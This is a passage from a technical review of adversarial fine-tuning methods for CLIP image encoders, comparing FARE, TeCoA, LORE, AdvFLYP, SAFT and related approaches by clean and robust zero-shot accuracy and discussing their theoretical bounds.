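The choice of distance measure seems to matter little. Replacing the squared Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences left average zero-shot clean accuracy at 48.6% on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder. FARE compares only the class token, a single output vector that summarises the image. Adding the vectors for individual patches to the comparison used more memory and brought no improvement, even in assistants that read those vectors.

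### What a small drift guarantees

CLIP classifies by cosine similarity, so FARE's case depends on whether a small move in the embedding also means a small change in similarity. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that it does. For any text t with embedding ψ(t),

| cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ 2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / max( ‖φ₀(x)‖, ‖φ(x)‖ ).

The proof scales both image embeddings to length 1. The similarity with a text can change by at most the distance between them. Both the shift itself and the difference in length that the scaling removes contribute to this distance. Each contributes at most the size of the shift divided by the embedding's length, which gives the factor of 2.

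Suppose an image's original and fine-tuned embeddings both have length 10 and are 0.5 apart. The bound is 2 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.1, so the image's similarity to any text can change by at most 0.1. If the similarity was 0.30 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog", the worst case is 0.20 and 0.15, and "cat" still scores higher. Any two texts keep their order if their similarities were more than 0.2 apart, but a smaller gap could close.

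Gaps that large are unusual in CLIP. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) reports a typical similarity of about 0.25 between a CIFAR-10 image and its correct class text. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) tested the ViT-B/32 encoder on classes from CIFAR-100 and found an average similarity of 0.26 for correct pairs and 0.20 over all pairs. The median gap between the correct class and its closest rival was only 0.005. At that gap, the shift in the example would have to be at most 0.0125 to guarantee the answer. The theorem proves that classification is preserved as the drift approaches zero, but it guarantees little for encoders that have drifted as far as those in the table.

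### FARE's classification accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on ImageNet images without labels to compare it directly with TeCoA. The averages below cover the 13 zero-shot datasets, on which the original CLIP had a clean accuracy of 73.1%.

| Image encoder (ViT-L/14) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
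| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE kept about seven more points of clean accuracy than TeCoA at each training budget. When trained at 4/255, it was also slightly more robust. When trained at 2/255, it was about as robust as TeCoA against attacks of 2/255 but 6.5 points worse against attacks of 4/255.

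In these rows, FARE trained at 4/255 beat TeCoA trained at 2/255 on all three measures, with 61.1% clean accuracy against 60.0% and clearly higher robust accuracy. A user who cares about zero-shot tasks could therefore choose this FARE model over the TeCoA model without losing accuracy on average.

TeCoA remained better on ImageNet, where its labels helped. With training at 2/255, FARE's clean accuracy there was 74.2%, six points below TeCoA's and close to the original CLIP's. Against attacks of 4/255, TeCoA's accuracy was 37.3% and FARE's was 16.6%.

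On the ViT-B/32 encoder, FARE's robustness also fell faster than TeCoA's beyond the training budget. After training at 1/255, FARE had a zero-shot clean accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 53.1% for TeCoA and 64.1% for the original CLIP. The two methods were almost equally robust at 1/255 (38.0% and 38.2%), but at 4/255 robust accuracy was 2.9% for FARE and 9.6% for TeCoA. One possible reason is that TeCoA's cross-entropy loss keeps widening the gaps between classes, while FARE's loss only pulls embeddings back to the original ones, in which the gaps are small.

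FARE's clean accuracy depends partly on the learning rate. In tests on ViT-B/32 at 4/255, a rate of 0.00001 gave 48.6% zero-shot clean accuracy, and a rate ten times higher gave 44.4%. The higher rate raised robust accuracy by about five points on ImageNet, but only about two points on the zero-shot datasets at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate to preserve clean accuracy.

### Whether the labels are to blame

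FARE drops the labels that TeCoA uses and trains the encoder to match the original embeddings. Because FARE makes both changes at once, comparing the two methods cannot show which change matters more.

In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained four existing methods on ImageNet under the same settings, using the ViT-B/32 encoder and a budget of 4/255. Zero-shot clean accuracy was 40.7% for TeCoA, 40.9% for TGA-ZSR, 42.6% for PMG-AFT and 47.6% for FARE. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was between 23.0% and 24.0% for all four, so FARE's higher clean accuracy did not come from weaker robustness on the zero-shot datasets. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR also use the original model as a reference, but they combine it with labels and recovered much less clean accuracy. On ImageNet itself the order was reversed, with FARE the least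 accurate and least robust.

Nguyen and colleagues then combined the two approaches in a method called CARE. It trains one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's, and each has an extra term that makes it learn from the other on clean images:

- The FARE encoder matches the class scores of the TeCoA encoder.
- The TeCoA encoder matches the direction of the FARE encoder's embeddings.

A third encoder, the one that users receive, is a running average of the weights of both.

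On ViT-L/14 with training at 4/255, the averaged encoder reached 62.2% zero-shot clean accuracy, slightly above FARE's 61.1%, and 78.1% on ImageNet, compared with FARE's 70.4%. It was also about two points more robust on the zero-shot datasets at 4/255. With training at 2/255, the labels reduced zero-shot clean accuracy, which was 63.6% compared with FARE's 67.0%, but robust accuracy at 2/255 was five points higher.

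The two encoders' results help to explain this. At 4/255, the encoder with FARE's loss had a zero-shot clean accuracy of 61.4%, so learning from a label-trained encoder did not harm it. The encoder with TeCoA's loss fell to 50.5%, below the 54.2% of ordinary TeCoA, even though it was matching the other encoder's embeddings. Labels therefore seem to do little damage when they only indirectly influence an encoder tied to the original embeddings, but much more when they are the main target of adversarial training. The comparison is inexact because CARE reuses Schlarmann and colleagues' published TeCoA and FARE results for this encoder but trained with five times their learning rate.

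### LORE and the limit on clean drift

FARE's loss counts only the worst perturbed version of each image, so it can fall while the clean embedding moves away from the original. Suppose one encoder leaves an image's clean embedding in place, but an attack can push it 9 units away, for a loss of 9² = 81. A second encoder moves the clean embedding by 6 units, and an attack can push it to a distance of 7 from the original, for a loss of 7² = 49. FARE's training favours the second encoder, even though its clean embedding is further from the original.

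In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) observed such drift early in training. They ran FARE on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, with budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. At the larger budgets, clean accuracy dropped sharply in the first steps and stayed low. They think the encoder loses much of what it learned in pretraining during these early steps, then settles into a poor solution.

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty for clean drift to FARE's loss:

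L(x) + λ · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖²

Khodabandeh and colleagues trained models with different fixed values of λ and plotted their clean and robust accuracy. Each gain in robustness cost a great deal of clean accuracy. Their own method, LORE (Lagrangian-optimized robust embeddings), gave a better trade-off curve. It sets a limit on the drift of each image instead of penalising all drift:

minimise E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

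subject to ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖φ₀(x)‖² for almost every image x.

Training minimises FARE's loss. The limit on squared drift is ρ times the squared length of the original embedding, so the same ρ works for long and short embeddings. For an embedding of length 10 and ρ = 0.1, the squared drift may be at most 10, a distance of 3.16. A larger ρ gives the encoder more freedom. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained ten models with different values of ρ and found that as ρ increased, robustness rose and clean accuracy fell.

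Gradient descent cannot directly enforce a separate limit for every image. LORE therefore uses a Lagrangian, which turns each limit into a cost with an adjustable price. With θ for the encoder's weights, the problem becomes

max over ω, min over θ of E[ max over δ of ‖φ_θ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² + λ_ω(x) · ( ‖φ_θ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² − ρ‖φ₀(x)‖² ) ].

The factor λ_ω(x) is called a Lagrange multiplier. The bracket after it is positive when an image's embedding has drifted too far and negative when it is within its limit. If the limit is 10 and the squared drift is 14, the bracket is +4, and raising the multiplier increases the whole expression. If the squared drift is 6, the bracket is −4, and the multiplier should fall. A small two-layer network with weights ω computes the multiplier from the image's original embedding, so LORE does not have to store one for every training image. The network's last step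 always outputs a positive number, because a negative multiplier would reward drift.

Training alternates between the encoder and the multiplier network:

1. PGD finds a perturbation that moves each image's embedding as far as possible from the original clean one.
2. The training program updates the encoder five times on the same perturbed batch, lowering the distance under attack plus the cost of clean drift.
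3. It updates the multiplier network once, to raise the price for images above their limit and lower it for those below.
4. It moves on to the next batch.

A fixed λ gives the penalty the same weight for every image throughout training. It penalizes embeddings that are already close enough to the original, which limits robustness for little benefit, and it may still be too weak when the embeddings begin to drift. LORE's multiplier can be high in the early steps, when clean accuracy is most at risk, and fall later.

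Adjusting a single multiplier for all images would enforce the limit only on average. Two images with limits of 10 and squared drifts of 2 and 18 would satisfy it, even though the second exceeds its limit. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that this version had similar clean accuracy to the network but clearly lower robust accuracy. The per-image multipliers therefore seem to help by giving some images more room to become robust.

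Even with the network, LORE does not strictly enforce the limit. At larger budgets, the clean embeddings still moved far from the originals early in training, and LORE then gradually brought most of them back within the limit.

### LORE's results and the strength of its baseline

Khodabandeh and colleagues trained FARE and LORE on ImageNet with the ViT-B/32 encoder and tested them on the same 13 zero-shot datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used. The original CLIP had a clean accuracy of 64.0%. Robust accuracy in the table was measured against attacks with the same budget as in training.

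| Training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, robust | LORE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 18.2% | 22.5% |
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 41.2% | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| 10/255 | 28.0% | 41.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |

LORE was better on both measures at every budget, and its advantage in clean accuracy grew from half a point to more than 13 points. The average robust accuracies at the two largest budgets are inflated by PCAM, a two-class dataset. Its score of about 50%, the same as guessing, contributed almost four points to each average.

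It is odd that a limit on drift should also improve robustness. LORE minimises the same adversarial loss as FARE but chooses from fewer encoders, so the lowest loss it could possibly reach is no better than FARE's. Khodabandeh and colleagues conclude that the limit steers training away from poor solutions. If so, FARE could also improve with better training, and results from other groups suggest that it does:

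| Method, trained at 4/255 | Trained by | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | Khodabandeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 18.2% |
| FARE | Schlarmann and colleagues | 48.6% | 21.9% |
| FARE | Nguyen and colleagues | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| LORE | Khodabandeh and colleagues | 50.2% | 22.5% |

All four rows use ViT-B/32 and average over the same 13 datasets, although the attacks and other test details differ slightly. When LORE is compared with FARE as Schlarmann and colleagues trained it, its advantage shrinks from 5.5 to 1.6 points in clean accuracy and from 4.3 to 0.6 points in robust accuracy. At a budget of 1/255, both methods reached 60.5% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was 38.0% for FARE and 38.7% for LORE.

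The number of updates may explain much of this. Khodabandeh and colleagues gave FARE and LORE the same number of passes over the data, but LORE updates the encoder five times per batch, while FARE normally updates it once. They also used batches of 448 images per GPU, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues used 128 in total for their main models, so FARE got less than a third as many updates per pass. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that LORE did worse with one encoder update per batch than with three or five. A fairer test would give FARE the same number of updates.

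The extra updates add fairly little compute because all five use the same attack. On ViT-B/32, LORE took 68 minutes to reach 20% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 86 for FARE. But on ConvNeXt-B, another type of encoder, LORE took 57 minutes and FARE took 26.

Embedding matching needs no text, so it also works for encoders that were never paired with a text encoder. Khodabandeh and colleagues applied both methods to DINOv2, an image encoder that learned from images alone. They kept a fixed classifier on top of it and measured accuracy on ImageNet, which they had also used for fine-tuning:

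| DINOv2 encoder | Training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, robust | LORE, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 (small) | 4/255 | 69.2% | 77.3% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| ViT-S/14 (small) | 8/255 | 55.1% | 75.1% | 8.1% | 13.7% |
| ViT-B/14 (base) | 4/255 | 78.3% | 80.2% | 44.0% | 49.6% |
| ViT-B/14 (base) | 8/255 | 69.4% | 80.5% | 16.0% | 21.8% |

Robust accuracy is again measured at the training budget. Clean accuracy improved most on the small encoder at 8/255, where FARE had done worst. At 4/255, the small encoder gained eight points of clean accuracy and lost almost no robustness. These results do not measure zero-shot accuracy, and the doubt about the number of updates applies here too.

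Clean accuracy sometimes collapsed even with the limit. Fine-tuning a LAION-trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-100 at 8/255 left clean accuracy on that dataset at 28.2% with LORE and 17.0% with FARE. With a ViT-B/16 encoder at the same perturbation budget, clean accuracy was 70.5% with LORE and 26.5% with FARE.

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) extends embedding matching beyond classification by using FARE's target for models that recognise where a photograph was taken. It adds a loss on how the model ranks matching photographs, since a small change in an embedding can alter that ranking.

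### How much the limit guarantees

Khodabandeh and colleagues also showed that if an image's drift is within LORE's limit, its cosine similarity with any text can change by at most 2√ρ. This follows from the same argument as FARE's theorem, with √ρ as the largest allowed shift relative to the length of the original embedding. They present this bound as the reason LORE preserves the match between images and text.

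Khodabandeh and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 when they trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at budgets of up to 4/255. The bound is then 0.63. Typical similarities between images and texts are only 0.20 to 0.26, and the median gap between the correct class and its closest rival was 0.005 in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, so a change of 0.63 could reverse almost any answer. To guarantee that the answer stays the same at the median gap, ρ would have to be about 0.0000016, roughly 64,000 times smaller.

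The bound can be tightened, but it remains far larger than the median gap. An image embedding that moves by √0.1, or 32% of its length, can turn by at most 18.4 degrees, which limits the change in any similarity to 0.32. Class texts also resemble one another, so a shift in the image embedding tends to raise or lower its similarities to them together. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* found that CLIP's class texts are closer to unrelated texts than to the images they describe. If two class texts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other, the gap between the image's similarities to them can change by at most about 0.20, which is still 40 times the median gap.

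LORE still kept 57.0% clean accuracy at 2/255, so the drift in training must be far less harmful than the worst case the limit allows. The evidence that LORE preserves CLIP's classifications is therefore experimental. The limit is also the same in every direction, although a small move towards the text embedding of a wrong class can do more harm than a large move that changes the image's similarity to every class text equally.

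## Keeping the pretraining objective and using richer text

FARE and LORE preserve the original embeddings without using text. Xing and colleagues use image captions, as CLIP's pretraining did. CLIP learned to match each web image with its caption, whereas TeCoA moves about 1,200 different ImageNet photographs towards the same template sentence. Xing and colleagues argue that this damages the encoder, and that switching from varied web images to a curated, labelled dataset worsens the damage.

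The idea comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In a paper also called *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on labelled images with its pretraining loss instead of cross-entropy. This outperformed more complex methods, but they left open the question of why.

A small experiment by Xing and colleagues supports the argument about data. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder on unperturbed images, using 100,000 image–text pairs from the web or 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Average clean accuracy over 14 other datasets was 62.03% before fine-tuning, 62.14% after training on the web pairs and 60.46% after training on ImageNet. TeCoA loses more than ten points on the same datasets, so the choice of data explains only a small part of that loss, unless perturbations magnify the effect of the data.

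### The contrastive loss

CLIP's pretraining loss is contrastive, meaning that it compares every image in a batch with every text in the batch. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between image i and text j, N the number of pairs and τ the temperature. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ].

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image i, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for text i. The other pairs in the batch supply the wrong answers, so the loss needs no list of classes.

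Suppose a batch has three pairs with these similarities:

| Image | "our tabby asleep on the sofa" | "muddy spaniel after a walk" | "sunset over the harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Harbour | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With τ = 0.1, the cat picture's own caption gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + e² + e) = 67%, and the loss for the whole batch is 0.35. Suppose an attacker perturbs the cat picture so that its similarities with the first two captions swap. The probability of its own caption drops to 24%. The spaniel caption is now equally similar to the cat and dog pictures, so the probability of its correct picture also falls, from 67% to 47%. The loss rises to 0.65.

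### AdvFLYP

AdvFLYP (adversarially finetune like you pretrain), a method from Xing and colleagues, trains on perturbed images with CLIP's contrastive pretraining loss. CLIP's pretraining data is not public, so Xing and colleagues drew one million random pairs from LAION-400M, a collection of web images and their captions. For each batch of 256 pairs, PGD takes two steps with a budget of 1/255 to raise the loss. It optimises all the perturbations together because each one affects the loss on the other pairs. AdvFLYP then updates the image encoder to lower the loss.

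The text encoder stays frozen, unlike in CLIP's pretraining. Training it as well lowered clean accuracy by two points and robust accuracy by almost four.

The basic version reached 54.27% clean accuracy and 34.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, both nearly three points higher than TeCoA. It recovered a little over a quarter of the clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost.

Xing and colleagues worried that attacks on noisy web pairs would distort the image embeddings and that training on them would harm the encoder. They therefore added two kinds of regularisation. The logit-level term is the same as PMG-AFT's teacher and consistency terms, with the batch's captions in place of class names. The feature-level term compares embeddings directly. With u(x) for the student's embedding scaled to length 1 and u₀(x) for the original model's, it is

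‖u(x′) − u₀(x′)‖ + ‖u(x′) − u(x)‖

for an image x and its perturbed version x′. The first distance limits the drift from the original model, and the second limits how far the attack can move the embedding. They also tried both terms with TeCoA. Robust accuracy in the table is under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Added terms | AdvFLYP, clean | AdvFLYP, robust | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
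| None | 54.27% | 34.94% | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| Logit-level | 53.86% | 37.40% | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| Feature-level | 57.50% | 35.01% | 52.31% | 32.94% |
| Both | 55.84% | 37.74% | 54.22% | 33.88% |

In AdvFLYP, the feature-level term added 3.2 points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness. The logit-level term made the model more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. Xing and colleagues chose the version with both terms and did not tune their weights. Someone who mainly wants to preserve clean accuracy would do better with the feature-level term alone.

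### The dispute over feature-level terms

With TeCoA, by contrast, most of the gain came from the logit-level term, and the feature-level term added only about one point. Wang and colleagues had also found that PMG-AFT worked better with probabilities than with features, although they compared features from an earlier layer, not the final embeddings.

Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy web data, which they think lets attacks push embeddings further away. They found that the angle between clean and perturbed embeddings on 256 images averaged about 34 degrees in the original CLIP, 7 after AdvFLYP and 6 with both terms added. But these images came from ImageNet, and the comparison did not include TeCoA, so the result does not establish that web data causes more distortion.

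Results on labelled photographs count against the explanation, since feature-level terms evidently can help without noisy data. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adding FARE's embedding-matching loss to a TeCoA-style label loss on ImageNet gave 49.7% zero-shot clean accuracy and 23.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.3% and 21.8% for TeCoA. The embedding term in CAW likewise raised clean accuracy by about two points on TinyImageNet. The embedding being matched may matter more. FARE matches the original model's embedding of the clean image, whereas the term used by Xing and colleagues matches its embedding of the perturbed image, which the attack may also have distorted.

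The number of texts could also explain the difference. On ImageNet, the logit-level term compares probabilities over 1,000 class names, which probably leaves a 512-dimensional embedding little room to drift. AdvFLYP's batches have only 256 captions, which leaves more drift for a feature-level term to correct.

### Separating the data from the objective

AdvFLYP changes the images, the text and the loss all at once. Xing and colleagues also trained versions that change fewer of them:

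| Training images | Text | Loss | Zero-shot robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Class template | Cross-entropy, logit-level term (PMG-AFT) | 33.89% |
| ImageNet | Class template | Contrastive, logit-level term | 33.33% |
| ImageNet | Generated captions | Contrastive, both terms | 36.93% |
| Web | Original captions | Contrastive, both terms | 37.74% |

Changing only the loss, without added terms, gave 51.66% clean accuracy, practically the same as TeCoA. The contrastive loss is at a disadvantage with class templates because it treats two images of the same class as a mismatch even though their texts are identical. A random batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 such pairs.

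For the captioned version, the image-description model Qwen2.5-VL described each photograph in up to 50 words. This version achieved about four fifths of AdvFLYP's gain in robustness over PMG-AFT. Richer text therefore seems to matter more than web images, though the added feature-level term may have contributed. Xing and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the captioned version, so the experiment doesn't show which change does most to preserve it.

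Increasing the web data from 100,000 to a million pairs raised the clean accuracy of the version with both terms from 53.66% to 55.84% and its robust accuracy from 31.79% to 37.74%. Batches of 512 or 1,024 pairs raised clean accuracy further but lowered robustness. Xing and colleagues suggest that PGD finds weaker perturbations when it has to optimise so many at once.

Training on web data costs accuracy on ImageNet itself. Xing and colleagues tested AdvFLYP on the same ImageNet variants as PMG-AFT, with these clean accuracies:

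| Dataset | Original CLIP | PMG-AFT | AdvFLYP, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 61.74% | 52.43% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 65.10% | 59.94% | 60.40% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 29.71% | 12.32% | 13.32% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.47% | 36.91% | 37.07% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles) | 33.28% | 21.47% | 22.36% |

AdvFLYP was more than nine points worse than PMG-AFT on ImageNet and at most one point better on the others. Like PMG-AFT, it lost more than half of the original accuracy on ImageNet-A. Since AdvFLYP never trained on ImageNet, overfitting to ImageNet can't be the main reason for this drop.

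### Captions and descriptions

Richer text can change the attack as well as the training target. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured this on 10,000 ImageNet images with generated captions. An attack against the class template lowered the images' average similarity to the template from 0.285 to 0.120, but lowered their similarity to the captions only from 0.313 to 0.203. Much of what the captions described survived the attack, so training against this attack does less to make the encoder preserve those details.

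The paper's method, QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), adds a contrastive loss on captions to FARE's loss, and PGD maximises the two together. A captioning model writes about 50 words per photograph before training starts. On the ViT-B/16 encoder with a budget of 4/255, the results over 16 zero-shot datasets were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
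| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE's loss with class labels | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| FARE's loss with captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Captions were better than labels on both measures, but most of the protection for clean accuracy came from FARE's loss. Keeping only the nouns in the captions barely changed the results, at 51.1% and 25.6%. Naming several things in the picture may therefore matter more than describing them in full sentences.

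*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* keeps the class labels but replaces the template with several descriptions per class, such as a platypus looking like a beaver with a duck's bill. A test on six kinds of animal motivated this change. Every attack against the template lowered the image's similarity to the template, but only 64.8% of the attacks also lowered its similarity to the descriptions.

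The method, SAFT, works in three steps:

1. A language model writes descriptions of each class. In a variant called SAFT-M, the model also sees five example photographs.
2. CLIP's text encoder compares each description with the class name, and SAFT keeps the five closest. This filters out false descriptions, such as a dog with wings.
3. PGD lowers the image's average similarity with those five texts, and the update to the image encoder raises it again.

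SAFT also uses TGA-ZSR's loss, so the fairest comparison is with TGA-ZSR. After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, zero-shot clean accuracy was 54.58% for TGA-ZSR, 55.27% for text-only SAFT and 56.01% for SAFT-M. Robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 31.50%, 35.35% and 33.78%, respectively. Text-only SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR was 3.85 points under PGD-100 but only 1.17 points under AutoAttack.

After one pass over ImageNet, SAFT-M reached 63.69% clean accuracy, compared with 62.54% for a CLIP model fine-tuned on clean images. Because that baseline was also fine-tuned, the comparison does not measure how much of the original CLIP's accuracy SAFT-M kept.

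The benefit of using several descriptions is uncertain. In an ablation on four datasets, including TinyImageNet, average robust accuracy was 50.26% with one description, 43.87% with three, 53.21% with five and 45.11% with ten. Clean accuracy stayed between 76.6% and 77.8%. The six-point drop in robustness from one description to three suggests that variety is not the main cause of the gain. SAFT needed 38.8 GB of memory, compared with 21.3 GB for TGA-ZSR.

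The paper reports a ten-point robustness advantage over FARE on the larger ViT-L/14 encoder. On three of the 15 zero-shot datasets, though, SAFT's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

### Class hierarchies

In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add broader class names, such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal" for a wolf, instead of longer descriptions. They found that encoders trained with TeCoA, PMG-AFT or FARE were vulnerable to attacks on these broader classes, and that such attacks often changed the prediction for the specific class too.

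For ImageNet, the method takes the broader classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. It then maps CLIP's embeddings into hyperbolic space, which suits a tree because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows with depth. Broad classes lie near the centre and specific ones near the edge. Since no single photograph represents "canine", the method averages the embeddings of the wolves, dogs and foxes in a batch. PGD then searches for one perturbation per image that raises the classification loss at every level, with the most weight on the specific class.

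A further term keeps each image at a set distance from its class text, so that different pictures of a wolf do not collapse onto the word "wolf". This addresses the problem that Xing and colleagues see in TeCoA. In the ablation by Dong and colleagues, the hierarchical loss raised average clean accuracy from TeCoA's 52.62% to 59.27%, and adding the distance term raised it to 62.35%. Broader class names did little by themselves, since training on them in ordinary Euclidean space gave only 53.24%.

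The full method reached 62.14% clean accuracy over 15 datasets, including ImageNet, with a ViT-B/32 encoder and a budget of 1/255. FARE reached 59.67% and the original CLIP 64.90%. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 44.34%, compared with 37.93% for FARE. Unlike FARE, the method also attacks the text input and trains the last layer of the text encoder, so the hierarchy may not account for all of the improvement over FARE.

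The hierarchical method's lead of about 2.5 points in clean accuracy shrank to 0.8 when Dong and colleagues trained and tested at 4/255. At that budget, their method had 38.75% clean accuracy and 14.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The FARE encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at the same size and budget had scored about ten points higher in clean accuracy and seven points higher in robust accuracy. The two studies use different but overlapping datasets, but the original CLIP scores about the same on both sets, so the hierarchical method may have beaten a weak version of FARE.

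## Staying close to the pretrained weights and normalization statistics

The methods described so far change the training loss or the training data, but they don't directly limit how far the weights move from their pretrained values. If a model loses clean accuracy because its weights move too far, the direct remedy is to limit that movement.

Wang and colleagues tracked the relative L2 distance between CLIP's weights and their original values while fine-tuning on TinyImageNet. The distance grew during training. Adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights further than fine-tuning on clean images did, and it also reduced clean accuracy more. This is consistent with the larger distance causing the accuracy loss, but training on perturbed images could also cause both.

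### Penalties and interpolation

Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and θ the weights in training. An L2 penalty adds the squared distance between them to the fine-tuning loss:

L(θ) + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and the fine-tuning loss is (θ − 0.90)², which is lowest at 0.90. With λ = 1 the total is lowest at 0.70, and with λ = 3 at 0.60. (Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero instead, so it does not protect the pretrained values.)

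Linear interpolation leaves the training alone and mixes the two sets of weights afterwards. If θ₁ are the fine-tuned weights, the mixture is

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁.

With α = 0.25, the weight in the example ends at 0.60, as it did with λ = 3. Suppose a second weight also starts at 0.50 and has its optimum at 0.90, but the loss is nine times as sensitive to it. The penalty with λ = 3 leaves this weight at 0.80, while interpolation puts it at 0.60 again. The penalty lets the weights that matter most for the new task move further, whereas interpolation treats all weights alike. However, interpolation needs only one training run, after which an engineer can try any number of values of α.

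Interpolation became popular in ordinary fine-tuning under the name WiSE-FT. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) tested equal mixtures of the original and fine-tuned weights. Mixing improved every fine-tuning method in the comparison on DomainNet, which shows the same classes in photographs, sketches and other styles, and on which CLIP is already accurate. On iWildCam, wildlife photographs on which CLIP does poorly, the fine-tuned models were better without mixing. Adversarial fine-tuning combines the two situations because CLIP is accurate on clean images but has almost no robustness. Mixing its weights back in should therefore restore clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy.

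### Constraining outputs or weights

Wang and colleagues accept that interpolation and weight penalties can reduce overfitting, but argue that PMG-AFT's constraint on the model's outputs works better because neither of the other methods is designed for zero-shot robust accuracy.

Their evidence is a plot of average clean and robust accuracy over 16 datasets, in which PMG-AFT beats interpolation on both. The plot only weakly supports a general preference, because it shows interpolation as a single point, although varying α would have produced a curve. They also report no figures for a weight penalty, and their ablations only compare constraints on outputs with constraints on features.

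Other results give better reasons to doubt that distance from the pretrained weights is what matters. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clean web pairs and found that zero-shot accuracy barely changed, although they say that changing CLIP's weights makes it generalise less well even when the training images are clean. Wang and colleagues also kept the encoder's weights fixed and trained visual prompts, which are adjustable values added to the image and to the encoder's input. With TeCoA's loss, average clean accuracy fell to 28.50%, compared with 46.99% after full fine-tuning.

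### Accuracy along the path

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so one network's first neuron may respond to fur and its second to wheels, while another network has them in the opposite order. In the averaged network, both neurons respond partly to fur and partly to wheels.

*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) trained curved paths between ordinary and adversarially trained networks and still found a stretch of high adversarial loss along them. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) attributes such barriers mostly to mismatched neurons. Matching the neurons of two robust CIFAR-100 networks before connecting them shrank the barrier considerably, but this doesn't show whether the same would happen on a path from an ordinary network to a robust one.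 Fine-tuning should at least avoid the mismatch, because both ends of the path come from the same pretrained model.

In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) took a vision transformer that was robust on ImageNet at 4/255, fine-tuned it on clean images for up to three passes, and interpolated between the weights of the two versions. Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell gradually as the weights moved toward the fine-tuned version. But they started from a robust model, whereas adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP starts from an ordinary one. They note that short fine-tuning does not work well from an ordinary classifier.

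Interpolation is convenient, but it may also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues interpolated between networks trained against different kinds of attack. The best mixture withstood all of the attacks on 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained against all of them together.

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) interpolates far less of the network. Its vision transformer has separate class tokens for clean and adversarial images but shares its other weights. Moving from the clean token to the adversarial one again trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, and the best compromises lie nearer the adversarial token.

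### How much movement each layer tolerates

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, combined interpolation with a choice of layer. Their method, RiFT, starts from an adversarially trained network and tries to win back clean accuracy:

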